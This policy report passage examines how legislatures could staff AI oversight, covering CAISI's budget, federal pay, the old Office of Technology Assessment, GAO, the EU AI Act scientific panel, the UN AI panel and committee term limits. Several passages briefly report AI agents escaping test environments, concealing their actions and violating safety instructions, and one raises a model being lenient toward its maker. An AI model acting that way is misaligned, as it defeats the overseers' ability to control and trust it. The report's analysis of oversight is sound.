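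The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the American centre to grow, estimates that a technical post there costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that price, $10 million would pay for 28 people and nothing else. The institute estimates the centre's total funds at $15 million rather than $10 million, because it adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It thinks a basic version of the centre needs $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million.

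These estimates come from an advocate, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to give the centre a legal basis, reached a similar figure. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he expected the centre to need close to $100 million a year. His bill provides $20 million. He offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount.

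The centre has other difficulties besides money. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research and lacked a permanent leader. In April the government had hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to move three senior officials there. Supporters think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more influence and funding.

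The change makes it harder for a congressional committee to tell why the centre has published nothing about a model. The centre may have found nothing, run no tests, or been told not to publish. A committee with its own evaluation specialist could ask for the raw results and judge them. Without one, it would have to ask the centre's officials whether their findings were complete.

### Competing with developers' pay

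The Institute for Progress bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the highest federal pay at around $250,000, which it calls a fraction of what industry offers even to median AI talent. In 2023 the House capped salaries for its own staff at $212,100.

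In 2025 Anthropic advertised many research jobs at base salaries from about $300,000 to more than $500,000, and shares in the company can be worth more than the salary. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has worked hard to hire from industry, advertised technical posts at much less, between about £65,000 and £145,000.

The AI Office faces hiring obstacles besides pay. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, it can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities, and Europe has few technical AI experts. One expert quoted in the article doubts that any formal rule requires the balance, but an informal preference can also slow hiring. CAISI, the American centre, has used a faster route. Its job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, invokes a power to hire directly when there is a severe shortage of candidates.

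Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House in July that the centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". A committee could do the same, offering two- or three-year posts that give unusual insight into how developers work. People who have already earned well in industry can afford to take such a post, as can academics on leave. But someone on a short tour is thinking about the next job, and the obvious employers are the companies the committee is investigating.

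The committee can limit this incentive but can't remove it. Technical staff should sell any shares in developers before they start, and a former employee should stay off inquiries into that employer for at least a year. The committee should also check whether confidentiality agreements prevent former employees from using what they know. CAISI's advertisement requires a confidential financial disclosure, which is a sensible minimum for committee staff too.

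### Does more staff mean better oversight?

Congress has fewer people to do this work than it once had. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* cites a 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration, which found that committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and by more on some committees that deal with science and technology. The review also found that the number of hearings fell by 63% between the Congress of 1979–80 and that of 2015–16. The academy observed that growing numbers of messages from constituents had taken time from policy work in members' own offices.

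Much of the fall in committee staff came in 1995, when a new Republican majority cut the House's committee staff by about a third. Some of the decline in hearings would probably have happened without these cuts, because the House also abolished three committees that year and party leaders were taking over work that committees used to do.

Joel Aberbach's *Keeping a Watchful Eye* (1990) reports that committees together spent 146 days on oversight in roughly the first half of 1961, and 587 days in the same period of 1983. Committee staff about tripled over those years. Aberbach attributed the increase in oversight to several causes, including larger staffs, tighter budgets and greater distrust of government.

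Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower's *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016) compares the executive orders that presidents issued from 1905 to 2013 with the resources available to Congress. Presidents issued fewer orders when the opposing party controlled Congress, but only when Congress was well resourced. This fits the idea that a legislature needs staff to constrain an executive it opposes.

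All of this research is observational, and a legislature may hire more staff because it already plans to confront the executive. Counts of hearings or orders are also a poor measure of quality, since a committee could double its hearings and still believe misleading answers. The case for technical staff rests more on the mistakes they prevent, such as treating 100 test runs without a failure as proof of safety, than on any measured effect of headcount.

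Committees need experienced staff as well as enough of them, and Congress loses a lot of experience to turnover. LegiStorm, which tracks congressional employment, found that House staff turnover in 2021 was the highest in at least twenty years. Elections add to the losses because House rules give the minority a third of a committee's core professional posts. On a committee with thirty of these posts, Republicans will go from twenty staff to ten in January 2027.

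Departing staff often become lobbyists. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator fell by 24% when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients had evidently been paying partly for access. The most senior congressional staff must wait a year before they lobby their former committee but, like former members, may advise a developer immediately. An AI committee could hold its staff to the two-year limit proposed for members.

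### Where to find expertise

A committee can combine several kinds of staff and adviser:

| Source | Cost to the committee | Time to start | Usual stay | Main risk to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent shared staff | Full salary | Months | Years | A later job with a developer |
| Partisan staff | Full salary | Weeks or months | Often until control changes | Loyalty to party leaders |
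| Outside-funded fellows | Little or nothing | Next annual intake | About a year | The funder and the next employer |
| Agency detailees | Little, if the agency keeps paying them | Weeks or months | Up to a year | Return to an agency under scrutiny |
| Contracted advisers | A daily fee or fixed contract | Days or weeks | One inquiry | Other clients |
| Support agencies | Usually none | Days for a briefing, a year or more for a study | The office outlasts individuals | Pressure on its budget |

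Commons committees rely on permanent officials who serve all members and keep their jobs after an election. Most congressional committees have separate majority and minority staff. Partisan staff can be useful because a minority that distrusts the chair needs somebody to check the chair's work. But two small technical teams are a poor use of scarce specialists, and a developer could give each team a slightly different account.

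The House committee on modernising Congress, which worked from 2019 to 2022, hired one staff for both parties. An AI committee could likewise share its technical staff, investigators and records manager, and let each party keep its own lawyer or policy adviser. The chair and the senior minority member should both agree before anyone hires or dismisses a shared specialist.

Fellows can bring recent technical experience at almost no cost to the legislature. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973. In December 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund a group of the association's fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices. The association said the companies had no influence over the fellows.

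Supporters of stricter regulation have funded fellows too. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies, received much of its early money from Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was also an early investor in Anthropic. A funder can have influence without giving instructions, by choosing applicants who already share its view of the risks, but neither case shows that a fellow changed a bill to please a funder.

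A committee should ask who funds the organisation that pays the fellow, and publish the answer. It should refuse fellows funded by a developer or by a person or foundation with large holdings in one. A general fund run by the legislature could accept donations without letting donors choose the fellows or the offices where they work. Fellows should not be the only people who understand a case, because most leave after about a year.

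Detailees are employees whom an agency lends to another body, such as a committee. The Institute for Progress suggests using them as a stopgap at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, but warns that they wouldn't be enough to staff even a basic version of it. On a committee, a detailee from CAISI or the AI Security Institute could explain how tests work and what the published results leave out. But detailees would find it awkward to investigate managers who will later review their performance, so they are better suited to questioning developers than to questioning their own agency.

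Contracted advisers are the quickest source of help. Commons committees often appoint specialist advisers, usually academics, and pay them by the day. This works well for a narrow question, such as whether a security flaw existed before a certain update. But few people know frontier models well, and they often consult for developers, so the contract should require advisers to list their recent clients. Standing panels of these experts need more detailed rules, because committee members often rely on them for years.

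### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress once had its own research office for questions like these, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often took expert advice on a programme from the same scientists who had designed it and would spend its money. Congress created the OTA in 1972 to give itself an independent source of advice. A Congressional Research Service history describes the office in detail.

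A board of twelve legislators, three from each party in each chamber, governed the US Office of Technology Assessment. The office's director also sat on the board but had no vote. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board could issue subpoenas by majority vote. It appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director early.

Committee chairs could request studies from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) on their own behalf, or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of their committee. OTA's board could also start a study, as could its director after consulting the board. OTA's reports set out policy options and their likely effects without recommending any of them, so members of both parties could use the reports.

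Congress capped the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) at 130 employees from 1978 and at 143 from 1985. OTA relied heavily on contractors to cover fields its own staff didn't know. Its annual funding rose from $2 million in its first year to $21.3 million in 1995, worth $33.4 million in 2019 prices. Over more than two decades it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

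Critics of OTA most often complained that it was slow. A full report could take 18 months or more because it required careful research and outside review. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House Science Committee, said that too many reports arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Supporters replied that OTA also gave briefings, testimony and short memos while its longer studies were under way. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House, argued in 2006 that many of its reports were still useful.

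A long study of nuclear waste or missile defence can stay useful for years, but a study of a particular AI model probably can't. If OTA had begun an 18-month study of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, it would have finished in January 2028. A study of how to design secure test environments, however, might stay useful through several generations of models. A modern office would need to write short notes for current inquiries and reserve long reports for questions that will still matter when they are finished.

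The other damaging criticism was bias. An OTA report doubted that President Reagan's planned missile shield would work, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some staff of trying to discredit the programme. Experts from the programme and from Los Alamos National Laboratory also questioned the report's accuracy. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the report, and they commended it and told him not to withdraw it. Their review did little to settle the dispute, because Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence. Holt later said that OTA had simply concluded the technology wouldn't work as claimed.

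In 1995 the new Republican majority in Congress was looking for savings. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible for the budget of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), said OTA had done a good job but duplicated other agencies. Amo Houghton, also a Republican, tried to keep most of it by cutting its budget from $22 million to $15 million, removing 50 of its 190 jobs and moving the rest into the Congressional Research Service. The plan failed, and Congress stopped funding the office. It never repealed the law that established OTA, so it could revive the office by paying for it again. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to do so, but the final budget left it out.

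The Office of Technology Assessment's evenly divided board gave both parties a say in its work but could not protect its budget, which Congress voted on every year. The founders of a similar office for AI have more reason to worry about funding than about the board's composition. Funding the office for several years at a time would help, though a majority could still cancel the money. Dozens of legislators who rely on the office for quick answers might protect it better than a few committee chairs who receive long reports.

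### The offices that took over

Congress gradually gave some of OTA's work to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency. GAO did a trial assessment in 2002, on using fingerprints and other physical traits for border security, but had published only 16 assessments by April 2020. In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO created a dedicated science and technology team.

That team had 49 staff at the start and a projected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). Its staff held more than 100 advanced degrees, including 41 doctorates. By early 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, and in 2024 it gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations. Consultations address the old complaint about speed, since a member can get one in time for a hearing the following week.

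Little of this work concerns frontier developers directly. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, by the agency's acting head (Brown, 2026), lists 44 assessments completed or under way since 2019. Eight have AI in their titles, and four of those are about medicine, drug development or natural hazards. The other four cover AI for cybersecurity, how developers build generative AI, its commercial development, and its effects on people and the environment. None of the titles refers to testing the most capable models or losing control of them. GAO spends at least 95% of its resources on work that Congress requests or mandates, so an AI committee could change this by asking for a study of either topic.

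GAO is also under financial pressure. A proposal to cut its budget put an estimated 2,200 jobs at risk, and Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* reported officials' fears that technology assessment would disappear. Congress instead kept GAO's 2026 appropriation at the 2025 level, but rising costs still forced GAO to shrink. Under Brown's request for 2027, its total workforce would be 10.2% smaller than at the end of the 2024 financial year.

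Britain's nearest equivalent is the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, or POST. MPs and peers interested in science founded it in 1989 with charitable money, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. Its board includes MPs, peers and outside scientists. POST is much smaller than OTA was. It mostly writes short briefings, often about four pages long, which outside experts review before publication. Doctoral students commonly spend three months there on fellowships funded by research councils and learned societies.

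Three-month fellowships are a cheap way to explain a subject to legislators, but they are too short for a fellow to follow a developer from one model to the next. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) can prepare a British committee to begin an inquiry, but the committee still needs its own staff to investigate a particular company.

### Letting AI tools read the documents

A developer that wants to hide an awkward email can hand over 100,000 documents along with it. Reading them at two minutes each would take one person about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of work. An AI tool that picks out the 5,000 most relevant would cut this to about 170 hours.

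Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could help Congress and the courts oversee expert agencies. Governments need specialists to manage complex technology, but outsiders find it hard to check the specialists' work. AI could explain technical material, identify the assumptions behind a decision and search large records cheaply. Caputo is writing about agencies, which usually have to keep a record of their reasons. A company may have no such record. An AI tool can make the company's documents easier to search, but it can't supply reasons that nobody wrote down.

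GAO has an innovation lab with 15 staff, and it plans to use AI more widely in its audits. Brown suggested that other legislative agencies could use some of GAO's tools. In 2025 the House began giving thousands of staff access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A committee that used Copilot to investigate OpenAI would depend on one of OpenAI's major investors.

A supplier that staff depend on might learn from their searches which incident they are examining. It could also change its prices, withdraw a product or alter the model halfway through an inquiry. The model might be too lenient in assessing evidence about its maker, and staff would have trouble telling whether the leniency was deliberate, accidental or an ordinary mistake.

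A committee should never rely on a developer's own model to review that developer's documents. It could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on computers the legislature controls, so that the model's maker would not see the documents or the searches. The committee would need someone to maintain the system, and the model might be less capable than the best commercial ones.

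Staff also need to measure what the tool misses. They can mix 50 documents they know to be relevant into the collection and count how many the tool finds. They can also read a random sample of what it rejected. If the tool rejects 95,000 documents and staff find nothing relevant in a sample of 300, up to about 1% of the rejected documents, or 950, could still be relevant, by the same arithmetic as for the clean test runs. Finding nothing relevant in a sample of 3,000 would lower the limit to about 95, but reading that many would take 100 hours.

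One missed email can matter more than hundreds of routine ones, so investigators should choose some files to read in full, regardless of what the tool recommends. For the Hugging Face breach, those would include the messages engineers sent in the hours before and after they realised what the agents were doing.

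## Appointing an expert panel

An expert panel lets a regulator or legislature call on people who understand frontier models without employing them full-time. The European Union has written some of the most detailed rules on who can join such a panel, who pays its members and what they may read. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed sixty specialists to the scientific panel that Article 68 of the AI Act requires.

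The panel advises the Commission's AI Office and helps national authorities when they ask. Unlike ordinary advisory groups, it can also formally warn the AI Office about a dangerous model.

### How the Commission chose sixty people

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* allows at most 60 experts on the panel. Before each two-year term, the European Commission consults the board of national representatives and sets the number of experts to match the expected workload and the expertise needed. It chose the maximum for the first term.

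Nationality rules determine many of the seats. The Commission must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if qualified people apply and the panel can still cover the necessary subjects. One seat for each of these 30 countries would fill half of a 60-member panel. Their nationals must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48, which leaves at most 12 for everyone else.

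According to the European Commission's list of members, 49 experts come from those states and 11 from elsewhere. Seven of the states, including Belgium, have the maximum of three experts, six have two, sixteen have one, and Liechtenstein has none. The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom have two each, and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine have one each.

These quotas depend on citizenship, not on where people work. Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI* reports that only one of the three Italians lives and works in Italy, and the other two work at Oxford and Cambridge. A government may therefore get a national on the panel without gaining an expert its own regulator can easily consult. The quotas also exclude a fourth German, however good. The EU has a political reason to accept these drawbacks, because national authorities share enforcement of the act.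 A single country's legislature has no such reason and should allocate seats by area of expertise.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists eight subjects:

- testing what models can do and what effects they have
- methods of assessing risk
- technical safeguards
- misuse and other dangers after release, including biological weapons
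- cyber-attacks that use AI
- developers' own security
- dangers that emerge from a model's behaviour, such as deception
- measuring the computing power used in training

Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and proven expertise in at least one subject. Sixty experts spread evenly over eight subjects would give seven or eight per subject, enough to form a small team even after some stepped aside over conflicts of interest. A national panel could probably manage with sixteen, two per subject.

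Qualified applicants who are not selected go on a reserve list. If an expert resigns or the Commission dismisses one, it can appoint a replacement from the list for the rest of the term without advertising the post again.

The Commission named the panel's members eight and a half months after applications closed on 14 September 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission had intended to rely on the panel's warnings from August 2025 until it gained full investigative powers a year later. But there was no panel for ten of those twelve months. A legislature that wants expert help when a law takes effect should advertise for experts well before it passes the law.

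### Working in teams of three

A panel of sixty avoids some of the problems of a sixty-member committee because its members rarely need to work on the same thing. For each task, the Commission consults the panel's chair and may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. Sixty people could form twenty such teams without anyone serving on two.

Even so, the panel supplies fewer hours than its size suggests. Suppose each expert can spare 100 hours a year and spends 30 of them on meetings and votes. The remaining 70 hours from each of the 60 experts add up to 4,200, about as much as two and a half full-time analysts work in a year. The panel is valuable mainly because, when an unusual problem comes up, one of its members is likely to know about it. The AI Office still needs its own staff to do most of the work.

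The rapporteur and contributors receive a fee only for tasks that the AI Office requests. Panel members may start preparing a warning on their own initiative, but the regulation then covers only their travel expenses. They would therefore have to work for free to warn the AI Office about a danger it had overlooked or preferred to ignore. A better rule would pay each member for a fixed number of hours of self-directed work per year.

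The AI Office also provides the panel's secretariat, together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The members recommend a chair by majority vote, but the Commission makes the appointment.

Under Article 68, experts must neither seek nor take instructions from anyone. The AI Office can still influence them, because the Commission decides which tasks to assign, who works on them and whose term to renew. This influence matters mainly if the panel concludes that the AI Office has been too lenient.

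### Issuing a warning

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal test for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model's capabilities are great enough to meet that test if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model, or require the developer to reduce the risk.

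An alert needs the approval of a majority of all the members, which is 31 of 60, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. If only 42 members take part, 74% of them must vote in favour. The regulation allows the panel to adopt a "silence procedure", in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. Absences would then no longer count against an alert, but a developer could reasonably question one that passed because members hadn't replied.

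The threshold for issuing a warning has a large effect on what the panel can detect. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of the 60 experts independently has a 40% chance of recognising this. The chance that at least 31 of them recognise the danger is only about 4%, but the chance that at least 20 do is 88%. If the model is harmless and each expert independently has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that 20 or more make that mistake is only about 1%. Real experts share many of the same mistakes, so the difference between the thresholds would be smaller. But a majority rule can easily suppress a warning about a danger that only a minority of specialists know how to recognise.

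The Commission chose a majority because an alert can have serious consequences for a developer. This reason is less persuasive because an alert imposes nothing by itself. The AI Office reviews the alert and decides whether to act. It can ask for more information first, and has two weeks to decide once it considers the alert complete. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not expressly require it to explain why.

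### Getting documents from a developer

The panel can't demand documents directly from a developer. A rapporteur can ask the AI Office to obtain them if at least a third of the members, 20 of 60, authorise the request. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses.

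This check makes sense because a few experts could otherwise use public powers to satisfy their curiosity or collect a company's trade secrets for their own research. The AI Office may also know that it already holds the documents. But the office shouldn't make the final decision when the request concerns its own failure to investigate. The panel should then be able to appeal, perhaps to the board of national representatives, which already receives regular reports on the requests and the AI Office's decisions.

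If the AI Office agrees, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read the documents, and only for a limited time. This protects the developer but makes it harder to issue an alert when the evidence is confidential, because at least 28 of the 31 experts who must support the alert will not have read that evidence. They have to trust three colleagues, who may be unable to tell them exactly what they found.

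Under a fairer procedure, the team could write a summary that left out trade secrets, the secretariat would check it for confidential details, and all sixty panel members would see it before the vote. The panel could also ask a second team of three to read the same documents and report separately. The vote would then depend less on one rapporteur's judgement.

The rules leave some doubt about how members working on their own initiative could obtain documents. Members may decide at any time to prepare an alert, but only a rapporteur appointed by the Commission can request documents. A legislature copying the rules should let the panel choose the rapporteur for any inquiry the panel starts itself.

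### Independence before, during and after the term

Throughout their two-year term, experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could compromise their independence. The call for applications extended this ban back to the day the candidate applied, but did not exclude people who had left a developer before then. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until October 2024, eight months before the Commission began looking for members.

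Excluding all former employees of AI developers from the panel would lose useful knowledge. Someone who recently worked at a developer knows which safety decisions leave a written record and which people make informally. But a former employee may still have friends, shares or grievances at the company, so the panel shouldn't choose one as rapporteur for a task about that company, at least for the first few years after they leave.

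Candidates must list past ties in a public declaration. The form covers jobs, consulting and unpaid posts from the previous five years, research money that went to the candidate's institution, current investments above a set value, and the interests of spouses, children and parents. If a candidate declares an interest, Commission officials can reject the candidate, keep them out of particular meetings or votes, or decide that there is no conflict.

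The ban on contracts with AI providers covers only the experts' own contracts, so a professor whose laboratory depends on a developer's grants could join the panel after declaring them. That may be unavoidable because companies fund much of the research in this field. The secretariat should still treat a large grant as a reason to keep the professor off tasks that concern that developer.

While the experts serve, the Commission publishes their declarations of interest but takes technical steps to discourage search engines from listing them. This protects the experts' families from some attention but makes conflicts of interest harder for outsiders to notice.

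Most members work in universities. Others work for public bodies, independent research groups or civil society organisations, some of which have strong views on AI policy. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, heads The Future Society, and another member, Adam Gleave, heads FAR AI. According to El Cronista's *UN*, an agency report on a September 2026 event, both argued that the world had so far avoided a major AI catastrophe either by chance or because the models involved had pursued very specific goals.

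Experts who are independent of developers are not necessarily neutral about regulation. Their views may well be right, and an expert without opinions on the subject would be of little use. But a panel needs some members who doubt the most serious warnings, because they are the most likely to find a weak argument before a developer's lawyers do.

Neither the regulation nor the call sets a waiting period after an expert's term ends. An expert could spend two years advising on how to regulate a developer and join it the following week, though the duty to keep its secrets would continue. A two-year ban like the one proposed for legislators would be a heavy restriction on people who are paid by the task. A one-year ban that covers only developers whose confidential documents the expert has read would be fairer.

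All sixty members' terms end together in 2028. Members can renew without limit, but the chair and vice-chair can renew those posts only once. The Commission could keep most of the panel and avoid a sudden loss of knowledge, or replace everyone at once, which staggered terms would have prevented. Unlimited renewal also gives a member who enjoys the role a reason not to annoy the Commission. A single longer term would remove that reason, but members who did little work would stay on the panel longer.

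### The first six months

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on recent incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and whether people can still monitor models' behaviour. The panel met about three months after the Hugging Face breach and four days before OpenAI answered British MPs' questions.

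The panel then suggested questions for the AI Office to send to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment. It also asked whether those cases had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed.

This work is useful, and the experts could do it without the votes of twenty members because the AI Office was already preparing its own requests. It shows little about what would happen if the experts and the AI Office disagreed.

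The panel first met in person on 23 November. Members spent the afternoon working out the scope of their first projects, on subjects including evaluations, cyber-attacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission mentions no alerts or formal opinions in its account of the meeting.

The Commission also gets technical help from beyond the panel. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that it had quietly hired outside specialists, including METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to help regulators recognise signs that a model might evade human control. A contractor can work on one problem for months, which few professors can do alongside their jobs, but the panel is better placed to judge whether the contractor asked the right questions.

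The Commission may also appoint a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf. If the appointment could make the member less impartial about a task already under way, the Commission must reassign that task. A legislature should copy this rule, because people rarely judge their own tests as harshly as other people's.

### Other ways to build a panel

The EU gave companies and campaigners a separate body, the AI Act's advisory forum. It has 174 members from industry, universities and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The Commission chose them from more than 700 applicants, as La Tecnica della Scuola's *AI Scientific Panel e Advisory Forum dell’Unione Europea* reports. Some EU agencies and standards bodies also have permanent seats.

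If each of the AI Act Advisory Forum's 174 members spoke for five minutes, a meeting would take fourteen and a half hours. The forum therefore split into groups at its second meeting, on 16 November, to discuss AI agents or AI companions, and each group reported its conclusions to the rest. The members also elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and one the others (European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*).

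Separating the two bodies lets developers and their customers explain how a rule would affect them without also judging whether a model is safe. This works only if officials keep the two kinds of advice apart. A company's opinion on the cost of a test is useful evidence, but the company shouldn't decide whether its model passed.

The United Nations panel on AI has no powers over developers. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, all for the same three-year term. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the panel's main job is to produce an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report.

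| | EU scientific panel | EU advisory forum | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 174 | 40 |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Two years | Three years |
| Who appoints them | Commission | Commission | General Assembly |
| Industry members | No employees of AI providers | Yes | Yes |
| Main work | Advice, alerts, requests for documents | Advice | Annual report |

The UN chose the members of its AI panel from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The appointments still drew political objections. The US government criticised the process as "nontransparent", the Inquirer reported, and Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment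 and functioning* (2025), the panel must have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. This rule helps governments accept the panel but does not settle disputes over particular members.

Despite its lack of powers, the UN panel responded publicly to the summer's incidents sooner than the EU panel. On 21 September it published a brief about how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes its warning that agents can adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal their actions. The UN panel didn't have to protect an enforcement case or wait for a regulator's approval, whereas the EU panel was helping to prepare questions that companies had to answer. A legislature may want a panel that can both publish promptly and help prepare such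 questions.

Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel and advised the British taskforce in 2023. Few people know as much about the subject. But if three governments hear the same warning from him, they have only one expert's opinion. Legislatures should check how many members their panel shares with others before they treat agreement between the panels as confirmation.

California nearly created a much smaller body. SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. It reserved seats for the AI industry, for open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, and for specialists in subjects such as AI safety. Nine people are few enough to discuss a decision properly, but a single industry seat gives one company's employee a say over competitors. The board never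 met, so nobody knows whether its other members would have limited that influence.

### What a legislature can copy

A parliamentary committee could adopt much of the EU design with few changes. It could advertise for experts in named subjects, publish their interests, keep a reserve list, assign teams of three and hear from companies separately. The chair and the senior member of the other main party should choose the experts together, so that neither side can dismiss the panel as the other's creation.

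The secretariat should belong to the legislature, perhaps within its support agency, because a regulator that ran it would be organising its own critics.

A third of the panel, or six members out of sixteen, should be enough to issue a warning, provided that the warning states how many members supported it and includes any dissent. The same six could require the committee to vote within two weeks on whether to ask a developer for documents, or to subpoena them where it has that power. The committee could refuse, but only by a recorded vote and with reasons given.

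*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that control requires identifiable people who can stop a dangerous action in time, so the ability to warn, audit or recommend is not control. By that standard, neither the EU panel nor a panel attached to a legislature has control, because each depends on someone else to act. The committee should therefore name the member responsible for answering each warning and set a deadline for the answer.

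The EU panel's alerts matter because the Commission has legal powers to enforce rules on developers. A legislature doesn't gain those powers by appointing similar experts. In Britain, where no regulator can yet block a release, the same alert could lead only to a hearing, a report or a request to ministers.

Experts also lack the authority that legislators get from being elected. They can estimate how often a model would help someone plan a cyber-attack, and how much a safeguard would reduce that risk. But whether the remaining risk is worth the model's benefits depends on how people value jobs, security and scientific progress, so two specialists may agree on every number in a safety report and still disagree about releasing the model. Voters can't remove an expert who makes that judgment badly. The panel should therefore report its estimates separately from its members' opinions on what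 to do, and leave the decision to people who have to defend it at an election.

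## Limiting how long legislators serve

Members of most congressional committees can stay until they retire, lose an election or move to another committee. But the two committees that oversee the US intelligence agencies began with limits on how long members could serve. Their history is the closest guide for an AI committee, because intelligence agencies, like frontier developers, keep much of their work secret and know far more about it than legislators do.

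### Why legislators cap their own service

Before the Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976, a few members of other committees supervised the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and they tended to defend it. *Committee Turnover and the Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (Milward, 2005) recounts that the senators who wrote the new committee's rules feared that its members, too, would start to identify with the agencies. They also wanted more senators to learn about intelligence.

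An AI developer may spend years building a relationship with a legislator through laboratory visits, briefings and campaign money. A cap on committee service limits how long the developer can benefit from that relationship. Former members also take what they learned to other committees, where they may handle AI bills. New members may question an arrangement that longer-serving members negotiated and don't want to call a failure, such as relying on a company's voluntary promises.

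The main drawback of term limits is that committees lose knowledge. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that learning the basics took half of a member's eight years. A limit can also discourage members from learning at all. In 1996 a commission on the intelligence agencies reported that some members, knowing they would have to leave, put their time into other committees.

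Frequent turnover may even make capture worse. The R Street Institute's *Spooks on the Hill* says that new members with little background in national security often rely heavily on staff who used to work for the agencies. A new member of an AI committee might similarly rely on a former OpenAI engineer to explain OpenAI's safety tests.

Legislators who oversee AI can get more outside help than those who oversee intelligence. Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence, has pointed out that Congress can turn to think tanks and interest groups for information in most fields, but that secrecy leaves it on its own in intelligence, according to Good Authority, a political science website. Independent testers and academics can teach a new member a lot about AI, but they can't replace a colleague who remembers what a developer said in a closed session five years ago.

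### The Senate's eight-year cap

The 1976 resolution gave the Senate committee fifteen members and let each serve for up to eight years in a row. It also asked the Senate to try to replace a third of the members with each new two-year Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (2004).

Most of the first members had joined at the same time, so many reached the cap together. Nine had to leave at the start of 1985 and another left for a different reason, so the committee replaced ten of its fifteen members at once. By Milward's figures, average experience fell from six years and five months to three years and three months.

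Later that year the Reagan administration began secretly selling arms to Iran, and the committee did not find out until the press reported it in November 1986. The newcomers can't fairly be blamed, because Reagan had ordered officials not to tell Congress. But the Senate had given up any chance that a more experienced committee would notice something odd.

The cap also made it hard to find an experienced chair who could stay. A senator who became chair after six years could serve only one more Congress. The Senate sometimes ignored the cap, letting John Glenn, Richard Lugar and Graham each serve ten years.

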